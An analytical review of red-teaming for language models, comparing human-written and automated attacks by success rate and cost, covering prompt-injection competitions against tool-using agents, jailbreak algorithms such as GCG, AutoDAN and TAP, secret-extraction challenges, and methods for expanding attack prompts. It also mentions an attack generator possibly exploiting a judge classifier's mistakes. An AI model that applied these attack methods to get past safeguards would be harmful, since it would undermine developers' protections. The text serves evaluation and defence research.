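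Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four sets of questions meant to be hard for models. Two had negative scores, including Bamboogle at −0.21, because models did better than people on them. The researchers' own set scored highest, at 0.31. Skilled trivia writers drafted its questions while watching how models responded, and an editor and the people who later answered the questions helped remove the faulty ones. In earlier trials, crowdworkers had often written ambiguous questions, so human authorship alone didn't prevent faulty ones.

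AdvScore applies to questions with right answers, and Sung and colleagues didn't test it on safety prompts. A similar check for safety might measure whether careful people agree on how a model should respond. If experts disagree about whether a request is dangerous, a model's answer to it is weak evidence of a failure. But AdvScore needs answers from skilled people, which its designers list as a limitation, so a developer who generated prompts to avoid paying people would still have to pay them to answer the questions.

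### Knowledge of particular people and places

A test set can contain varied, natural prompts and still ignore whole groups of users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that harms to LGBTQ+, young or migrant users may go unexamined if no prompt reflects their experience. It cites research in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgements to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. A test set written entirely in standard English can't reveal that difference, whether people or a model wrote it.

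Translating an existing set adds languages but not local subjects. According to *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), the multilingual set MultiJail consists of 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 15 that its makers curated by hand, all translated by humans. About 95% of the set comes from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who all lived in the United States. The translations can show whether a model's safeguards work in another language, but they are unlikely to include a slur, scam or political dispute that Americans don't know about.

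Local users' conversations can supply subjects for adversarial tests. *RICoTA* (2025) draws on 609 dialogues that users of a Korean social chatbot posted as screenshots in an online community. Some users tried to "tame" the chatbot, that is, to shape its replies to their preferences in an intimate relationship. A generator working from a standard list of harms, such as weapons and hate speech, might never produce prompts of this kind.

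These examples show what test sets contain or omit, but not how many harms local testers would find that a generator would miss. Measuring that would require having local testers and a generator attack the same model in the same language, then counting the harms that only one of them found.

The judge can miss the same local harms as the generator, and a generator trained on the judge's scores isn't rewarded for eliciting harms the judge misses. People can supply the missing definition of harm by labelling examples. To make GPT-3 produce obviously false statements, Casper and colleagues had contractors label 20,000 of the model's own statements as true, false or neither, with two labels for each. A generator trained with a classifier built from those labels wrote prompts about American politics and drew replies on subjects common in misinformation. For comparison, the researchers trained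 another generator with a classifier built from an existing collection of true and false claims. It learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier marked as false.

Labelling of this kind could bring in local knowledge if people from the relevant community did it. At ten seconds per label and $15 an hour, 40,000 labels would cost about $1,700. Low agreement could be a problem, though. In Casper's project, each statement's two labels matched only 60.5% of the time, and people may disagree even more about what is offensive.

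Generators have an advantage once someone has named a harm. A developer can request hundreds of prompts about a rare subject, including one that human testers find too distressing to write about. Yu and colleagues' pool of successful attacks eventually filled every cell of their grid, whereas the roughly 50 people who wrote most of Anthropic's attacks chose their own subjects. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful content, claims that automated red teaming now exceeds human-written prompts in success rate and diversity. It cites two studies, and the claim about diversity depends on how they measured it. A generator can score better than people on Self-BLEU without testing any harm that the people had missed.

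## Direct comparisons of human and automated testing

Several studies have compared human and automated testing directly, with conflicting results. On one security platform, users who ran scripts solved more challenges than users who typed prompts by hand. In a prize competition, the participants together succeeded in every scenario, while a search program failed in almost a third. The two studies counted success differently and allowed very different amounts of effort, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

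### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate comparable quantities. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Such a trial wouldn't show which treatment was better, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that the prompts and the judge must measure what the rate is supposed to describe.

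Comparisons of human and automated testing often give one side more tries. If each try has a 2% chance of success, a program that makes 50 independent tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50), while a person who stops after eight has about a 15% chance, even though their prompts are equally good.

The average success rate per try isn't enough to correct for this. Suppose every request in one set has a 2% chance of producing a failure on each try, while in another set 2% of requests always produce one and the rest never do. Both sets have a 2% success rate on the first try. After 50 tries, the expected share of requests that have produced at least one failure is 64% in the first set and still 2% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a Llama 2 model's replies more random. The success rate for single tries stayed near 20%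 except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of success.

Repetition can account for most of an attack method's apparent advantage. In one published evaluation of 17 methods, the best had a success rate of 88% against a small Llama 2 model, with about 50 tries per request. Plain requests, tried once each, had a success rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the plain requests 50 times each, they got the 83% mentioned earlier. They used a slightly different judge and a high randomness setting, so the five-point difference isn't exact, but the method clearly added much less than the original 57-point gap suggested.

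The same evaluation also had a validity problem. It reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts and found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one of them, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A judge can also make more errors on one attack method than another, for example if nonsense prompts draw garbled replies that the judge mistakes for harmful ones.

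### Scripts and manual attempts on Crucible

The largest comparison uses data from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode, where people try to make protected language models reveal a secret string or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from a program. The website confirmed each solution automatically, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

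The researchers counted success by user–challenge pair, meaning everything one user tried on one challenge.

| Approach | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| – automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| – mixed | 187 | 63.1% |

Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, so the same data yield rates of 2%, 48% or 70% depending on the unit and the group.

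Because users chose their own method, the 22-point gap between automated and manual approaches is not evidence that automation caused the extra success. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have more reason to write a script for a hard challenge than for an easy one. But the choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Based on their results for each challenge, the estimated manual success rate on the automated group's mix of challenges is about 48%, almost the same as the actual manual rate.

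Differences between the users are harder to rule out. Someone who writes a script to attack a language model probably has more skill and patience than the average visitor. The median user made 18 attempts across all challenges, and 41% of users never solved one. Visitors who typed a few messages out of curiosity and left count as failures of manual testing.

The number of attempts alone could also produce a gap of this size. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The first figure can't be right for all 868 sessions they labelled automated, since it would imply about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 72 attempts would produce at least one success 77% of the time,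 and eight attempts would do so 15% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and success rates on individual challenges ranged from 0.03% to 28% per attempt, but the calculation shows that automated sessions could succeed more often without better prompts.

The number of requests also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. The researchers first labelled sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 requests in total or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and the number of requests was its most important feature. Finally, two language models examined the sessions the classifier had picked out. One flagged 580 as automated and the other 881, so the size of the automated group depended heavily on the choice of model. This method could misclassify a persistent person typing quickly as automated,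 or someone whose script worked within ten requests as manual.

Manual solvers were often faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solvers. Mulla and colleagues describe this as about 5.2 times faster, but the two medians give a ratio of nearly eight. These times cover only successful efforts, and people tend to solve easy challenges by hand before they think of writing a script. Timing started at the first submission, so it also left out any programming done before then. Still, manual solvers were sometimes faster even where automation should have had an advantage. On one challenge that called for systematic searching, they took 3.9 minutes and automated solvers took 25.8.

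"Automated" on Crucible means that a program, written or chosen by a person, sent the requests. In more than half of the automated pairs, the user had also made attempts by hand. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence on whether a language model writes better prompts than a person.

Dreadnode has an interest in the result because it also develops an automated red-teaming agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) demonstrates the agent on a Llama model, with 68 goals and an operator who wrote no code. The Crucible figures may still be right, and the company published enough detail for others to check some of them. But the data don't fully support its conclusion that automation is underused, because nobody knows how the manual users would have done with scripts.

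### A prize competition and a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving people and a program the same task. It tested defences meant to protect AI agents from prompt injection, using tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. More than 500 people entered an online competition to attack the agents. The automated attacker was a search program that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose eight new prompts at a time, based on earlier attempts and their scores. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

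The competition and the search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each with a particular task, defence and target model.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, one run | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | less than 69% |

The first row gives people a large advantage. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, and up to 500 people may have tried it, while the program had one run. Pooling people has the same effect as repeating an attack. If each person had only a 2% chance of success in a scenario, at least one of 200 independent people would succeed 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and expect several independent runs to improve the search's results significantly, because those results varied a lot between runs.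 If each run had a 20% chance of success in a difficult scenario, at least one of eight independent runs would succeed 83% of the time. Longer runs might not help as much, since most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The comparison with individuals is fairer but very small, because only three people attempted the full list. The program beat two of them. It succeeded in 20 of the 29 scenarios (69%), while the best participant succeeded in about 22 (75%). The three also chose how much effort to put into each scenario. The result suggests that this program was about as good as a committed competitor, not that people are better in general.

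People needed fewer queries than the program. The best participant used as few as 50, whereas the program reached 69% with 800. But a person spends minutes thinking about each query, while a program needs only computing, so a method that uses fewer queries can still take longer or cost more. If the researchers counted each participant's queries separately, as their description suggests, the participants together may also have sent far more queries than the program did.

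The organisers also hid the models' names from participants and didn't tell them that a defence might be present. When the program attacked a defence that used a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Participants earned more points for shorter prompts and scored only if the agent could still finish its legitimate task, whereas the program only had to achieve the attacker's goal. Most of these differences favoured the program, but the pooling favoured the people.

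Participants look much less successful when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. In the challenge with the MELON defence, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. Nasr and colleagues note that beginners and people sending the same prompt repeatedly lower such averages. The averages also depend on who takes part. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the PromptGuard challenge, which came second, may have attracted better attackers, or participants may have learned from the first challenge.

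### What the competition cost

Ranked prizes, from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh, totalled $14,600. The organisers also paid $200 per challenge for the shortest successful prompt. If each of the 29 shared scenarios counted as one challenge, those awards would add $5,800. The total would then be $20,400, or about $700 per scenario. The actual total may differ, because the competition included other challenges and the scenarios may not match the prizes exactly.

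The prize total excludes the cost of the website, model fees, staff and the human judges who settled appeals, as well as the unpaid work of nearly everyone who took part. If 500 people averaged five hours each, their time would be worth $50,000 at $20 an hour. The organisers didn't pay this, but a company that hired testers would have to.

For the automated program, 29 scenarios with 800 queries each come to 23,200 queries. At an assumed 10 cents per query, including the model that writes the attacks, a full run would cost $2,320. The $20,400 in prizes would have paid for about eight runs, which might have closed much of the gap between the program and the pooled participants. The researchers' time building the program and the organisers' time on the competition would add to these costs.

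### Averages over different sets of models

Averaging results can change how human and automated attacks rank, even when every attack gets one try. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) tested four older models with human-written prompts from online forums and with three algorithms. GCG, like AttnGCG, searches for text to append to a request. AutoDAN evolves prompts over several generations, and TAP has one model write attacks while others assess them. The study used 200 prompts per kind of attack but didn't run every attack on every model.

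| Attack success rate per prompt | Phi-2 | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GCG | – | 9.0% | 0.5% | – | 4.8% |
| AutoDAN | 7.0% | 0.0% | – | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| TAP | – | 3.0% | – | – | 3.0% |

On Llama-2, the only model in TAP's average, TAP succeeded twice as often as the human-written prompts. The human-written prompts have a slightly higher average only because it includes Phi-2 and GPT-4, which failed more often. The published averages also understate GCG's lead over the human-written prompts. They suggest that GCG succeeded 1.3 times as often, but on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 together it succeeded 2.7 times as often. GCG did much better than the human-written prompts on Llama-2 (9.0% against 1.5%) and worse on GPT-3.5 (0.5% against 2.0%).

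Even the individual results are uncertain. Of 200 prompts tried on GPT-3.5, four human-written ones succeeded, compared with one from GCG. A second table in the same paper, which lists attacks developed on Llama-2 and transferred to other models, gives GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 as 15.5% instead of 0.5%. If the higher figure is right, GCG beat the human-written prompts on both models. The judge, GPT-4, also agreed with people on only 67.5% of the human-written attacks that the researchers checked, compared with 92.5% for GCG. Differences of a few percentage points mean little when the judge makes this many errors and its accuracy varies by type of attack.

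The researchers selected the forum prompts partly because users had reported that they worked, and then applied them unchanged. Their results therefore also don't show what people could do against these models with time to experiment. On Llama-2, the comparison was between ready-made human prompts and text that GCG had optimised against that same model.

### Newer comparisons

*GPT-Red* (2026) comes closest to a current comparison of human and generated prompts on the same tasks. OpenAI's researchers took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, removed the human-written attack from each and had a model write a new one. Every attack targeted GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, the attack succeeded about as often as the human-written ones. Letting GPT-5.5 try drafts on the target first raised its success rate. *GPT-Red*'s specially trained attacker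 had the highest success rate, well above that of the human-written attacks.

Using the same scenarios and target removes two of the problems in the older studies. But the human attacks already existed, so the researchers couldn't assign scenarios at random or give both sides the same budget. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by the competition's organisers, describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks drawn from the submissions, with up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. A human prompt written to beat one model may do worse on another, while the trained attacker could test and revise its drafts on GPT-5.1. The comparison is fairest for the untested GPT-5.5 attacks, and those only equalled the human ones.

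Training the attacker was also expensive, because OpenAI used roughly as much computing as it had for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. A company that constantly attacks its own models can spread that cost over a very large number of tests, but a small developer can't. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that the attacker is always better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. A comparison on fixed scenarios can't measure that ability.

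In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experienced red teamers about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or roughly $139 an hour, to attack agents protected by a new defence. They also attacked the defence with two automated methods. The main results count a case as broken if any attack, human or automated, succeeded. This is a sensible way to find out how weak a defence is, but the combined figure doesn't show whether the red teamers found anything that the automated methods missed.

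Differences in what human and automated testers miss can matter more than differences in their success rates. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared people with an AI agent called ARTEMIS on a related task, finding security flaws in computer systems rather than in language models. ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people had found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of them, it found each at least once, so it could carry out the attacks but hadn't recognised where to look. If the same is true of attacks on language models, a developer would gain more from having people suggest targets to a program than from using average scores to choose between people and programs.

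### Equal budgets

Organisers usually limit people by time and programs by the number of prompts, iterations or queries, according to the review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. These limits are hard to convert into each other. At $139 an hour, $1,000 buys about seven hours of an expert's time, or 144 attempts if the expert makes 20 an hour. At 10 cents per query, the same money buys a program 10,000 attempts. Giving each side 144 attempts would favour the expert, while giving each side seven hours would favour the program even more than equal spending does if the program can run many queries at once. Dollars are the relevant unit for a developer deciding how to spend a budget.

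Some claims about savings rest on estimates of human work rather than direct comparisons. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the cost of its automated system at about $12.50 per vulnerability and estimates that the system saves 3.9 hours of human work on each one. At $139 an hour, that work would cost $542, making automation 43 times cheaper. This ratio depends on the estimate of human time and assumes that experts would have found the same vulnerabilities, rather than fewer but more serious ones.

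### A fair trial

A fair trial would give both methods the same amount of money and count what testers found with each. For example, a developer could recruit 40 testers who can both write prompts and operate an automated system, give each a $3,000 budget, and randomly assign half to each method. Random assignment matters because the operator's skill also affects the results of automated testing. The developer would count all testers under the method they were assigned, including those who find nothing or give up, so that failed casual attempts don't accumulate on one side as they did on Crucible.

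The $3,000 has to cover wages, model fees and checking the results. If it all went to human experts, it would buy about 21 hours of their time and leave nothing for checking. Charging the full cost of building the automated system to one trial would overstate the cost of automation, while leaving it out would understate it. The developer could report the result with and without the building cost, along with the number of later tests over which it expects to spread that cost.

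Human testers and automated systems should attack the same versions of the same models, with the same information about defences and the same feedback after each attempt. *AIRTBench* does part of this by giving AI agents the same starting material that human participants receive on Crucible. One panel of judges should then assess all the models' replies without knowing which method produced them. If the panel uses an automatic judge to save money, people need to check a random sample from each group, because the judge may be more accurate for one than the other.

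The result should be the number of distinct, valid failures per $3,000. Near-duplicates count once, so someone has to group similar attacks first. The judges should also record which failures only one group found, because using both methods is worthwhile only if they find different failures.

The trial also needs enough scenarios to distinguish skill from luck. Each group would need about 870 independent scenarios to detect a difference as small as 75% against 69% with 80% reliability, which is 30 times as many as Nasr and colleagues had. About 75 would be enough for a gap as large as the one on Crucible. The trial should also repeat each run, since a single run of a search program can be unlucky. *GPT-Red* gives a useful example in its test of two automated attackers on ten scenarios. The researchers ran each attacker three times and plotted the number of successes against the computing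 used, which shows which attacker is ahead at any given amount of computing.

A budget of $3,000 for each of 40 testers comes to $120,000. Adding a third group of 20 testers, who could combine both methods, would bring the total to $180,000. That is less than a third of the cost of Anthropic's project, which was at least $600,000 including engineering and computing. None of the studies above combined random assignment with equal spending, so the number of distinct failures each method finds per dollar has not been measured.

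## Dividing the work between people and models

On Crucible, users who combined manual attempts with scripts solved 63% of their challenges, but that figure doesn't show which tasks are better left to people. A developer who builds a hybrid pipeline has to decide this in advance. The table lists four common ways to divide the work, and one pipeline can use several.

| Arrangement | What people do | What the program does | Where the saving comes from | What can go wrong |
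|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed expansion | Write and check seed prompts | Writes variants and removes near-duplicates | Each paid prompt produces many | Variants share the seeds' gaps |
| Assisted writing | Use, edit or reject suggestions | Suggests drafts as people work | Higher yield and sometimes faster writing | Suggestions narrow what people think of |
| Human filtering | Approve or reject finished drafts | Writes all the drafts | Nobody has to write | Reviewers approve faulty drafts |
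| Human direction | Choose the harms, sources and rules | Writes, tests and selects prompts | Human work hardly grows with the size of the set | A mistake in the plan affects every prompt |

### Assisted writing

The clearest evidence on cost comes from an experiment by Bartolo and colleagues that compared twenty ways of collecting questions. It tested question answering, not safety. A failure was a wrong answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage in which the correct answer was marked, so failures were much easier to recognise than harmful replies would be.

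The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to the twenty settings, offered the same basic pay in each, and collected 2,000 validated questions per setting. In eighteen settings, workers could press a button to get a suggested question from a language model trained on existing sets of questions. They could use, edit or ignore it. In six of those eighteen, the model also generated a suggestion for which part of the passage should be the answer.

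The settings also differed in which suggestions workers saw first. In some, these were the questions to which the assistant assigned the highest probability. In others, they were the questions on which the target model was least confident, or those it had answered worst in an earlier automated test ("hard suggestions" in the table). In adversarial writing, workers saw the target model's answers and earned a bonus for each valid question that fooled it.

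| Method | Median time per question | Valid and fooled the model | Time per validated model-fooling question | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 11,537 s | $48 |
| Ordinary, with probable suggestions | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 8,708 s | $36 |
| Ordinary, with hard suggestions | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 1,760 s | $7 |
| Adversarial writing | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | $20 |
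| Adversarial, with hard suggestions | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s | $5 |
| Adversarial, with hard suggestions and suggested answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | $3 |

Suggestions saved money mainly by raising the share of questions that fooled the model. Probable suggestions cut the median writing time by a third but the time per model-fooling question by only a quarter. In ordinary writing, hard suggestions barely changed the writing time but cut the time per model-fooling question by 85%. A program had already tested the hard suggestions on the target model, so even workers who never saw the model's answers started from questions that were difficult for it.

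The times in the fourth column are longer than the median writing time divided by the yield, probably because a few questions took much longer than the median. They also exclude validation, in which three other workers checked every question. Assuming each check took 20 seconds, validation would cost 25 cents per question. This would add about $13 to the cost of each question that fooled the model in unassisted adversarial writing, but less than $3 in the cheapest setting, where about one question in eleven fooled the model. A developer who only wants failures can avoid most of this cost by checking only the questions that fooled the model.

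The cheapest setting also depended on earlier human work, because its assistant was trained on AdversarialQA, a collection of about 30,000 questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. Writing that many questions at 61.5 seconds each would cost about $7,700. The setting saves about $17 per model-fooling question compared with unassisted adversarial writing, so a developer starting without such a collection would need about 440 model-fooling questions to recover the expense. The experiment produced only about 190 in that setting. An assistant trained only on ordinary questions still reduced the time per model-fooling question to 1,750 seconds, or about $7, when workers wrote adversarially and received hard suggestions.

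### What the cheaper questions were worth

Bartolo and colleagues also trained a question-answering model on each set of 2,000 questions and tested it on five collections. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. AdversarialQA has three parts, which people wrote to fool progressively stronger models.

| Training questions | Standard questions | AdversarialQA, weakest model | AdversarialQA, middle model | AdversarialQA, strongest model | Other subjects and sources |
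|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with hard suggestions | 84.7 | 45.5 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial writing | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, with hard suggestions and suggested answers | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

Questions written the ordinary way with hard suggestions fooled the model more than twice as often as questions written adversarially without help, but they made worse training data on all five collections, by as much as eight points. This may be because the suggestions made the questions more alike, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

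The cheapest setting scored 2.0 and 3.4 points higher than unassisted adversarial writing on the two hardest collections, and 1.1 to 4.3 points lower on the other three. The assistant was trained on AdversarialQA, and both collections where scores improved also come from AdversarialQA, so the gains may partly reflect the similarity between the training and test questions. A safety team could see the same pattern if it trained its assistant on old attacks and the new prompts covered those attacks well but others less well.

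The experiment measured how useful the questions were for training, not for testing, and a question that teaches a model little can still reveal a fault. Even so, a developer comparing the $20 and $3 methods should check what kinds of failure each one finds as well as how many.

### Working alone or in groups

Developers can also ask several people to write each prompt together. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 adversarial questions for a question-answering model, some alone and some in live sessions of two or three people. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing.

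| People in the session | Questions written | Model-fooling questions | Working time per model-fooling question, all people combined | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 49 | 21 | 1,537 s | $6.40 |
| Two | 37 | 19 | 2,778 s | $11.57 |
| Three | 14 | 5 | 4,424 s | $18.43 |

Dividing the combined time by the number of people gives about 1,400 to 1,500 seconds of clock time per result, whatever the group size. Extra people therefore raised the wage bill without making the sessions noticeably faster. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest that debate slowed the groups, because the three often disagreed about which questions would fool the model.

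They warn that 100 questions are too few for strong conclusions, and the three-person figure is based on only five successes. These counts also predate the final human validation. The researchers still recommend some teamwork because it made the task less tedious, but they suggest that people first write alone and then rank and improve the questions together. Writing alone first would keep one person's early idea from influencing everyone else.

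People working alone also improved with practice. The share of their questions that fooled the model rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth. A short trial with new writers may therefore overstate what human work would cost later.

### Expanding human-written seeds

In seed expansion, people don't have to write each prompt in the final set. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes Seed2Harvest, which applies this method to text-to-image models. Its seeds came from a public competition, described in *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), in which entrants looked for innocent-sounding prompts that produced harmful images. The organisers offered places on a leaderboard and opportunities to publish, and independent annotators validated the entries.

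The competition collected 6,105 prompts, and 3,748 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Sexual content was eight times as common as hate, so they chose 250 prompts from each of four categories: bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They selected these 1,000 seeds from as many participants as possible.

The researchers also read the participants' notes on how their prompts worked and grouped them into seven strategies. Four language models each wrote five variants of every seed for each strategy, or 140 drafts per seed. A program sorted the 20 drafts for each strategy into four groups by meaning and kept one from each. That left 28 variants per seed, for a planned total of 28,000. Some models refused to write variants of sensitive prompts, and the final set has 27,650.

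The 350 missing prompts are about 1% of the total, but they aren't missing at random. If they all came from one category, that category would lose 5% of its variants, most likely on the subjects a safety team most needs to test.

Five image models produced one picture for each prompt, and three automatic classifiers labelled 31%, 36% and 12% of the pictures unsafe. Quaye and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable to those of the human-written prompts, but the threefold difference between classifiers makes the absolute rate uncertain. *Lexically-constrained automated prompt augmentation*, an earlier project, used the same human-written collection and only two strategies. Its prompts had about 72% of the human prompts' failure rate for inappropriate content.

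The number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, and entropy rose from 5.28 to 7.48. If the entropy describes the spread over places and is in bits, this is like going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. The expanded set is much more varied by this measure, but it is also 28 times as large, and changing the place was one of the strategies the models were told to use. The increase shows that the models followed this instruction, but not whether the new prompts reflect what people in those places would find harmful.

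Expansion can still save a lot of money. Suppose a developer paid $1.50, Anthropic's lower crowd rate, for each of the 6,105 original prompts. That totals about $9,200, or $9.20 for each of the 1,000 prompts the project used as seeds. If a draft costs 0.18 cents, as in the earlier example of model fees, the 140,000 drafts add $252. The expanded set would then cost about 34 cents per prompt, before any testing. Checking each prompt at 50 cents would raise this to 84 cents and make checking the largest expense.

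Variants of one seed also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. If *m* variants share a seed and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent prompts is:

**effective number = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

With 28 variants per seed and an assumed correlation of 0.2 between results for variants of the same seed, 27,650 prompts estimate a failure rate about as precisely as 4,300 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number is about 1,900. A developer who wants a precise estimate may therefore do better to pay for more seeds and make fewer variants of each.

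Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, extended the method to three collections of prompts and reported success rates comparable to those of the human prompts, with an average increase of about twentyfold in geographic and demographic coverage. Choosing seeds, naming strategies and removing similar drafts could work just as well for chatbots, though some of the strategies depend on how objects look. The success rates don't apply to chatbots, because a harmful picture from an innocent request is a different kind of failure from a harmful answer, and the judges look for different things.

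SEAS uses seed expansion for chatbots and trains the generator as it goes. Diao and colleagues began with crowdsourced prompts, had people rewrite and label them, and added some open data. The resulting 18,000 prompts, 16,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, cover five kinds of risk and nine styles of attack. Experts also wrote 300 harmless prompts in the style of attacks to check whether a model was reacting to style instead of meaning.

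Rewriting a prompt can cost more than the original. Assuming it takes two minutes at $15 an hour, a rewrite costs 50 cents, while the fee for an accepted crowd prompt is about 28 cents.

In each round, the SEAS program made 5,000 seeds by joining three training prompts of the same type. The generator wrote five new prompts from each seed, and the target model answered every prompt five times, which gave 125,000 replies. The Llama Guard 2 classifier labelled them. The program then trained the generator to prefer prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and the target to prefer safe replies.

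Before the first round, the researchers trained the generator on the human-written prompts and the target on ordinary instructions, and the generator's attack success rate was 55%. After three rounds, the original generator succeeded only 3% of the time against the improved target, while the improved generator succeeded 74% of the time. The human-written prompts therefore led to attacks that worked much better than the generator's original output, without people having to write more. But every round drew on the same types of prompt, and the procedure did not require new ones. The generator may also have learned to exploit mistakes in Llama Guard 2, as happened with its predecessor in Rainbow Teaming.

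### Filtering a model's drafts

In human filtering, the model writes complete drafts and people only approve or reject them. The cheapest setting in the experiment by Bartolo and colleagues came close to this, because workers could request new questions and answers until they found a pair they liked. However, they could also edit both, and they requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some questions entirely themselves.

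How much money people save by filtering model-written drafts instead of writing prompts depends on the share of drafts that are valid. Suppose a person earns $15 an hour and needs 30 seconds to read a draft and 61.5 seconds to write a prompt. Reading a draft then costs 12.5 cents, and writing a prompt costs about 26 cents. If every human-written prompt were valid, filtering would be cheaper only when at least 49% of drafts were valid. Each valid draft costs 18 cents if 70% of drafts are valid, and 63 cents if 20% are.

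*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) measured how often model-drafted questions were valid in question answering. The researchers trained generators on different sets of human-written questions and checked 30 questions from each. Between 70% and 93% were valid, depending on the generator. Most faulty questions didn't match their intended answer, and generators trained only on adversarial questions made this mistake more often than one trained on ordinary questions. The percentages are uncertain because each sample was small, but the pattern suggests that harder drafts need more careful reading.

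The quality of the filtered set also depends on how strict the reviewers are. If 70 of 100 drafts are valid and a reviewer approves all 70 along with 10% of the faulty ones, 96% of the approved prompts are valid. If a tired reviewer approves half of the faulty drafts, this falls to 82%. With only 20 valid drafts, the same change lowers the valid share from 71% to 33%. A poor generator therefore requires better reviewers, who also have to read more drafts for each valid prompt.

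A program can reduce how much people have to read by first running every draft prompt on the target model and sending them only the apparent failures. To estimate the failure rate, they also need to read a sample of the other drafts.

### Setting the strategy and leaving the rest to a program

*SSP-Bench* (September 2026) leaves people even less of the work. For its safety tests, people chose the sources, wrote the rules and decided what counted as harm. A generator then proposed subjects, looked up real incidents and earlier adversarial prompts, and wrote new prompts based on them. Automatic checks removed drafts that were off topic, had an unsupported label or were of poor quality.

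After each round, three small models answered the new prompts. If the prompts were too easy or too hard for these models, the program adjusted the next round. The eight rounds produced 4,656 candidates. A larger group of models answered all of them, and the program selected 1,768 that were difficult, separated stronger models from weaker ones, and differed from each other and from existing tests. Of these, 830 came directly from the source material and 938 were rewritten variants.

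The selection made the set better at telling models apart. With the selected prompts, 94% of model pairs had safety scores more than one percentage point apart, compared with 85% for random selections of the same size. Replacing the three small models with stronger commercial ones hardly changed the final ranking of the models under test, so the small models were good enough to guide the generator.

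Two annotators independently labelled a random sample of 200 safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5% of them. Agreement rises to 97.5% if borderline prompts count as ones that a model should refuse. The annotators also checked 200 prompts that were intended to be harmless and to reveal excessive refusals, and agreed that 198 were harmless.

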